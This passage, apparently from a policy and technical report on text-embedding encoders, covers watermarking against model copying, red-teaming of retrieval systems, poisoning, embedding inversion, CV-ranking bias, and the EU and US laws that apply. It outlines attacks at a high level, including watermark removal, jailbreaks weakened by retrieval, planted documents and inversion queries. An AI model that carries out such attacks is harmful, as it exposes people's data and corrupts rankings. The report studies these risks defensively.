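1. The company secretly chooses the embedding w of an ordinary text as a target.
2. It chooses five other embeddings, called anchors, far from the target and from one another. Around each it marks out a region that contains 4% of a large sample of embeddings.
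3. When a customer's text falls inside a region, the company adds 0.4 × w to its vector and scales the result back to length 1. It leaves all other vectors alone.
4. To test a suspect model, the company sends it texts from inside and outside the regions, along with the target text. In a copied model, the texts from inside should lie unusually close to the target. A statistical test gives the probability (p) of so large a difference arising by chance.

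Chen and colleagues copied an OpenAI encoder from 2022 and tried to remove its GeoMark watermark by paraphrasing the texts, reordering or deleting coordinates, and stripping out suspicious directions. GeoMark detected the copy every time on all four collections. Each of the three older watermarks in the comparison failed at least once. Two failed on film reviews after a language model had paraphrased the texts, and the third failed when the researchers shifted the order of the coordinates.

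The main danger for everyone else is a false accusation. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt an earlier method, *RegionMarker* (2025), it wrongly flagged unmarked models on three of the four collections. GeoMark flagged none, but the test covered only models trained on unmarked vectors from the same encoder, so it provides little evidence about other innocent competitors. The threshold of p < 0.05 was also loose, since a company that tested 20 innocent models would expect to accuse one of them. All the real copies had p below 0.002, so a threshold of 0.002 would still catch them.

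The watermark hardly affected classification, with accuracy falling by at most 0.3 percentage points. Search may be more sensitive. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.80 to each of two documents, and all three vectors are at right angles to the target. If the query and only the first document fall inside a region, their similarity becomes

(0.80 + 0.4²) / (1 + 0.4²) = 0.83

while the second document's similarity to the query falls to 0.80 / √1.16 = 0.74. Two documents that were tied are now 0.09 apart because of where the company drew a secret boundary. A supplier should therefore measure the effect on rankings before marking vectors that customers use to compare people.

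Even a perfect watermark would protect only the supplier's property. It wouldn't make stolen vectors harder to invert or show whether a document is poisoned or a ranking is fair.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and logs

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, carries over well because many of its methods only need a new goal. Ben-Tov and Sharif, for example, adapted a chatbot attack for poisoning. But the tests need to cover the system people will use. An and colleagues found that prompts that defeated a chatbot's safety training often failed once the system added retrieved documents, partly because changing a prompt can change which documents it retrieves. Chunking and reranking also change the results of poisoning, so testing the encoder alone can overstate or understate the risk.

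Benchmarks carry over if researchers change what they count, as the tests of harmful search did by counting harmful passages instead of refusals. But developers usually compare encoders on MTEB, a collection of tests of how well encoders search, classify and group texts. Its English version has 41 tasks, and none of its categories covers safety. An encoder can therefore lead the rankings even if no one has measured how readily it finds dangerous material or how much a name affects a CV's score.

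Usage monitoring works better for a search operator than for an encoder's supplier. The operator can record who searched, what they typed and which documents came back, then look for patterns such as one account making hundreds of harmful searches. These logs also make the audit of 2,400 applicants possible. The logs are sensitive because they show what each person searched for.

The supplier receives texts and returns vectors, but the customer compares those vectors later on its own computers, so the supplier can't easily tell whether a customer is organising product reviews or guessing the reviewers' religion. Some attacks might still stand out, such as Zero2Text, which sends the encoder many nearly identical queries for each text it reconstructs. Someone who collects vectors to copy an encoder looks much more like an ordinary customer with a large archive. When people run an open encoder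 themselves, the supplier can't see any of their queries.

### What suppliers disclose

Cohere's *Representation Benchmarks* shows how a supplier can document an encoder's risks without measuring them. The page lists intended uses, such as estimating similarity and sorting customer feedback, and gives an unusually direct warning that it is "dangerous to use embeddings in CV ranking systems" because of known gender biases. It also names three kinds of misuse:

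- inferring the identity or demographic group of a text's author, or of people mentioned in it
- using classifiers that nobody can explain in order to avoid responsibility for unfair decisions
- letting automated systems make consequential decisions with no person involved

Cohere says that these uses break its rules and that it may restrict access, although it would often have trouble detecting them.

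The page promises safety benchmarks but gives no figures. It doesn't mention embedding inversion or poisoning, and its evidence for the CV warning is a 2019 study of other models. A customer learns that a bias may exist, but not how large it is in the encoder being sold.

Cohere gives more detail about its text generators. Its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* reports results from a bias test with nearly 24,000 prompts, covering profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Its *Safety Modes* lists built-in protections for the Command models but doesn't name Cohere's embedding or reranking models.

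Cohere warns about bias, while OpenAI's advice on sharing embeddings deals only with ownership, so a customer can't use these documents to compare the two companies' encoders on any of the harms covered here.

Researchers sometimes treat the absence of generated text as reassuring, although inversion, poisoning and unfair ranking don't require a model to generate any. Clavié and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval models contain poorly understood biases, but consider their own method unlikely to cause significant harm "due to its non-generative nature". That may be right for a method that only extracts features from existing encoders. The same reasoning, applied as a general rule, would excuse suppliers from measuring these three risks.

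A more useful model card would report four results for each encoder: how much text an attacker can rebuild from embeddings of texts of several lengths, how often harmful requests retrieve harmful passages, how selection rates change when testers swap the names on CVs, and how often ten planted documents reach the top ten results. Researchers have published a way to measure each one. The results would still depend on the customer's documents and settings, so a recruitment agency would have to repeat the name test on its own CVs.

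## Which laws and standards apply when a model only encodes, searches or ranks?

EU data protection law covers many stored embeddings, because the company that holds them can often tell whose text they came from. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover encoders, since the European Commission's test depends on what a model can generate. Hiring laws can apply to a ranking whatever kind of model produced it, but the AI Act's detailed rules for recruitment tools don't start until December 2027. Voluntary standards help mainly with security.

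### Are embeddings personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. The information doesn't have to be readable, so an embedding made up of 1,536 numbers can qualify.

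The leading recent case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte couldn't link a comment to the person who wrote it without information that the SRB held separately. Several people who had commented complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

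The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), gives three findings from the September 4, 2025 ruling that matter for embeddings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, so a regulator doesn't have to examine its content, purpose or effects to establish that. Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But an organisation's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depends on whether the organisation could identify those people when it collected the data, not on whether the recipient can.

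The Court was applying the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data identically, according to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts. Under the Court's approach, which the case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* calls "relative", the same vector can be personal data for one company and not for another.

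Regulators have given more guidance on models than on vectors. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on models trained on personal data. It considers such a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's data from it, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant. The opinion concerns what a model retains from training, but the same standard would be hard to meet for a database of vectors that an attacker can invert.

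### Deleting the text and keeping the vector

Suppose a customer complains to a company in writing. The company later deletes the complaint but keeps its embedding. The case about the SRB involved written comments, so extending it to vectors requires some argument. A complaint expresses an opinion and so relates to its author. The vector preserves part of what the author wrote, as inversion and attribute inference show. Whether the author is identifiable depends mostly on what else the company has kept:

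| What the company still holds | How it could identify the customer | Is the vector personal data for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The vector and a customer number | By looking up the number | Yes |
| The vector, and the complaint in a backup or an old email | By embedding the complaint again and finding the match | Almost certainly |
| The vector of a short text that included a name | By inverting it | Probably |
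| The vector of a long or very general text | Perhaps by comparing it with the customer's other writing | Uncertain |

When a vector is stored with a customer number, the number identifies the person and the vector adds information about them, even if nobody could reconstruct any of the original text. Inversion rates therefore hardly matter in this case. Many systems keep such a number so that a search result can be traced back to a record.

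The last two cases depend on how much effort counts as reasonable. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour. Training an inversion attack takes a few days, and inverting a short text then takes seconds, so the effort is hard to call disproportionate.

A customer with a valid right to erasure can therefore usually expect the company to delete the vector along with the text. If vectors are personal data for the company, their theft is also a personal data breach. The company must normally report the breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

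If a host such as Qdrant has only vectors and codes from a company that rents its vector database, the host could argue that it holds no personal data because it can't identify anyone. That argument fails if the original text is stored with the vectors, and it is weak if the host could recover the text from them. Whether or not the argument holds, the company has to tell its customers who will receive their data, because that duty depends on what the company itself knows.

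### A narrower definition, still under negotiation

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected, and the head of the EDPS warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

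Member states want to keep the current definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, a position they agreed on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not settled its position by then. The privacy group noyb, in *Ranking* (2026), analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules. An article from November 17, included in the list of German press coverage *Digitaler Omnibus*, still describes the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing definition applies for now.

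The Commission's version would probably make little difference to the company that keeps a customer number, because the company can identify the customer from its own records. It would matter more to hosts and to anyone who receives vectors without the names.

### Is an encoder a general-purpose AI model?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has a set of duties for "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't mention generating anything, but the Commission added that in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

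- its developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

An encoder that produces only vectors fails the second condition, however much computing went into it. It may well pass the first. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with 8 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 2 trillion tokens, and developers now commonly train text generators of that size on more. An encoder converted from one of them starts with all of that training. It loses its general-purpose status, if it does, only because it no longer writes.

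The Commission's reason is that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes them capable of more kinds of task. But a model that fails the test can still count in exceptional cases, if it is general and competent at a wide range of tasks, and a model that passes doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of things. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include models for transcribing speech, playing chess and forecasting weather, each trained with ten times the threshold amount of compute, but none of the examples is an encoder.

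The first exception could apply to a supplier. The same encoder can search legal files, sort complaints by topic, recommend shoes and detect duplicate questions, and developers build it into many different products. The introduction to the Act also treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general. But all the encoder's uses rely on placing similar texts close together, and another component has to turn the distances into something useful. Treating encoders as narrow fits the Commission's examples better, and they probably fall outside the exception. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

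Some search models are harder to classify. Alibaba's reranker scores documents by predicting the next word, so it still has the components needed to write text. If it can do little besides judge relevance, it resembles the speech transcriber, which passes the test but is too narrow to count. LLM2Vec-Gen trains only some special tokens and added layers, so the underlying language model can still write, even if it is used only for search.

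Suppliers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source suppliers are exempt from some of these duties. If encoders don't count as general-purpose models, a recruitment agency can't use these rules to find out what its encoder learned to treat as similar. Suppliers of encoders would also be exempt from the stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

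### What still applies to an encoder's supplier

The Act also regulates AI systems, meaning the products in which models are used. An encoder becomes part of a regulated system when a company builds it into a high-risk product, such as recruitment software. The company that supplies the product must then make a written agreement with the encoder's supplier about the information and technical access it needs to comply. An amendment adopted this summer, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), introduced fines for breaching this duty.

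Free and open-source components are exempt from the duty unless they are general-purpose models, so the classification matters here too. If all-MiniLM-L6-v2 isn't a general-purpose model, its publishers have no duty under this provision to a recruitment software company that uses it. The company remains responsible for the finished product and would have to do its own testing of the encoder.

### Ranking job applicants in the EU

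The Act lists recruitment and selection among its high-risk uses. The Commission's help page, the European Commission's *Employment*, sorts examples by what a tool does for recruiters:

| Tool | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5" | High-risk |
| Searches job boards and an agency's own CV database and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Within the category, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
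| Helps an applicant tailor a CV, and shows the advice only to the applicant | Outside the category |

The recruitment agency whose staff search CVs by meaning closely matches the second row. The third row fits less well, because a database that returns candidates in order of suitability does more than organise their details, and the order affects who gets an interview. The exemptions also don't cover systems that profile people, and automatically judging how well someone suits a job probably counts as profiling. The Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override it and make the final choice themselves, if its scores are a main input to their decision.

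Under the Act, a high-risk system must have risk management, records of its operation, human oversight and suitable data. It must also resist attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. These include confidentiality attacks, which seem to include embedding inversion, and inputs designed to make a model err, which could include a CV written to rank highly for a recruiter's query. An applicant who uses a tool to optimise that CV is outside the recruitment category, so those responsible for the recruitment system must guard against the attack.

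These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Parliament approved a postponement in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24, moved the start date for recruitment and the other listed uses to December 2, 2027.

The Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private agency that launched its CV search in November 2027 would be exempt from these duties until it made such a change. Replacing the encoder would probably count, because it changes the vector of every CV and can change every ranking.

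The same amendment makes fairness checks easier. The Act already allowed suppliers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission, under the same safeguards, to companies that use those systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems and models. An agency could therefore collect the data it needs for an audit. Discrimination law, not this permission, determines whether the agency may then choose applicants by group to balance a shortlist.

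### New York City's impact ratio

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It lets employers and employment agencies use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. One example of covered output in the city's rules is a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match a job description, which similarity search can produce.

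The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of them:

impact ratio = (rate for the group) / (rate for the group with the highest rate)

The rate is the share of the group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median for everyone. A similarity search gives scores, so its audit uses the median, which can hide much of the disadvantage. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the audit would report a ratio of 0.85 for the top half, which is above the warning level of 0.8. A recruiter who interviews only the top tenth would select the groups at a ratio of 0.70, which is below that level.

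The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. It also doesn't require an audit for age or disability.

The law is also narrow in scope, covering only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats a similarity score as one of several equal factors can avoid the audit. The city has also said that the law doesn't cover searches of a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for the particular job. That would exclude much of what the recruitment agency does, although the EU treats the same search as high-risk.

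### Mobley v. Workday

US discrimination law predates these tools and doesn't depend on how they work. The main test of how it applies to a supplier is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's recommendation system discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over forty have joined him, and all five report applying for hundreds of jobs through Workday with almost no success, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

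Workday would normally have a good defence because it doesn't employ the applicants. Mobley doesn't claim that it does, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). He argues that Workday acts as the employers' agent because they hand part of the selection to its software. The court allowed that theory to proceed in 2024, with support from the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to the law firm Seyfarth's review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), this opens the way to much wider liability for suppliers of hiring tools.

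The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even unintentionally. The rule suits a case about ranking because a rejected applicant would struggle to prove intent but might be able to show that a protected group receives lower scores.

On May 16, 2025, the court let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other affected applicants can join. Millions of people may be eligible. The court identified a single policy that could affect them all, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard at that stage, and the order doesn't establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

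In January 2026, Workday tried another defence, arguing that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, while the district court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. The foundation of AARP, a large advocacy group for older Americans, asked to file a brief opposing Workday's argument, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). If the defence succeeded, older applicants would have to prove that a supplier or employer meant to exclude them, and they would rarely find evidence of that intent in a biased encoder.

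Workday argued that California law didn't cover out-of-state applicants seeking jobs outside California. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under that law to proceed because the alleged discrimination took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). If that reasoning holds, a supplier based in California could face claims under the state's law from applicants in many other places.

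None of these rulings depended on whether Workday uses embeddings. The same theory could apply to a supplier that ranks CVs by cosine similarity, but probably not to one that sells only an encoder and has no part in how employers select candidates.

### What OWASP and NIST add

OWASP added an entry on vectors and embeddings to the 2025 edition of its list of ten risks for applications built on language models. It did so in response to requests for guidance on RAG and other embedding-based methods, according to the list's introduction, as quoted by the security company IronCore Labs. A 2026 edition keeps all ten categories but reorders eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

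The recommended measures are mostly ordinary security applied to a new kind of data. *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a summary by the security firm Cobalt, lists access controls, checks on data and its sources, and classification of data by sensitivity. OWASP's entry sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of text that an attacker may recover, so a company can follow it and still have vectors that are easy to invert. The entry could still carry some legal weight, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and after a breach a regulator could reasonably ask why a company had ignored well-known advice.

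The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2023, covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A ranking system fits that description even if it generates no text. Organisations that follow the framework identify the people a system could harm, measure the risks and assign responsibility for managing them, but they choose the measurements themselves. NIST's 2024 companion for generative AI concentrates on risks that text and image generators create or make worse, so a company that read only the companion could miss how the broader framework applies to its search engine.

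NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning addresses the technical problems more directly. It covers poisoning, data reconstruction and membership inference, and includes both predictive and generative models. It gives engineers and auditors common terms for these attacks, but it isn't a test of whether a particular encoder is safe. All of this guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

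### The model's type or its use?

The table applies each set of rules to the recruitment agency's CV search, as the rules stand in early December 2026.

| Rules | What triggers them | Effect on the CV search |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Information about an identifiable person | Covers the CVs and, in most cases, their vectors |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's type | Probably don't cover the encoder |
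| AI Act, high-risk systems | The use | Apply from December 2, 2027, to new or significantly changed systems |
| Local Law 144 | The use, in New York City | Applies if people have applied for the job and the ranking carries enough weight |
| US discrimination law | The effect on a protected group | Applies to employers, and possibly to suppliers that help select applicants |
| OWASP's entry | The use of vectors in an application | Voluntary |
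| NIST's framework | Any AI system | Voluntary |

Rules based on a model's type put duties on the developer, who knows how the model was trained and can fix it once for every customer. They are also easy to apply before anyone knows what the model will be used for. But the Commission chose text generation as its main sign of a powerful model, so these rules may not cover an encoder, even one used as widely as a model that generates text.

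Rules based on use avoid that problem, because an applicant in 41st place misses the interview whether a chatbot or an encoder produced the list. But they cover only the uses lawmakers thought to include. The AI Act's recruitment category doesn't cover a shop whose search results a dishonest seller has poisoned, or an archive that helps someone find instructions for a weapon. Duties based on use also tend to fall on the company closest to the applicant, which may know very little about the encoder it bought.

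Without its generation condition, the Commission's test would cover some large encoders, but not the most popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. With about 22 million parameters, that model would need more than 700 trillion tokens of training to reach the compute threshold.
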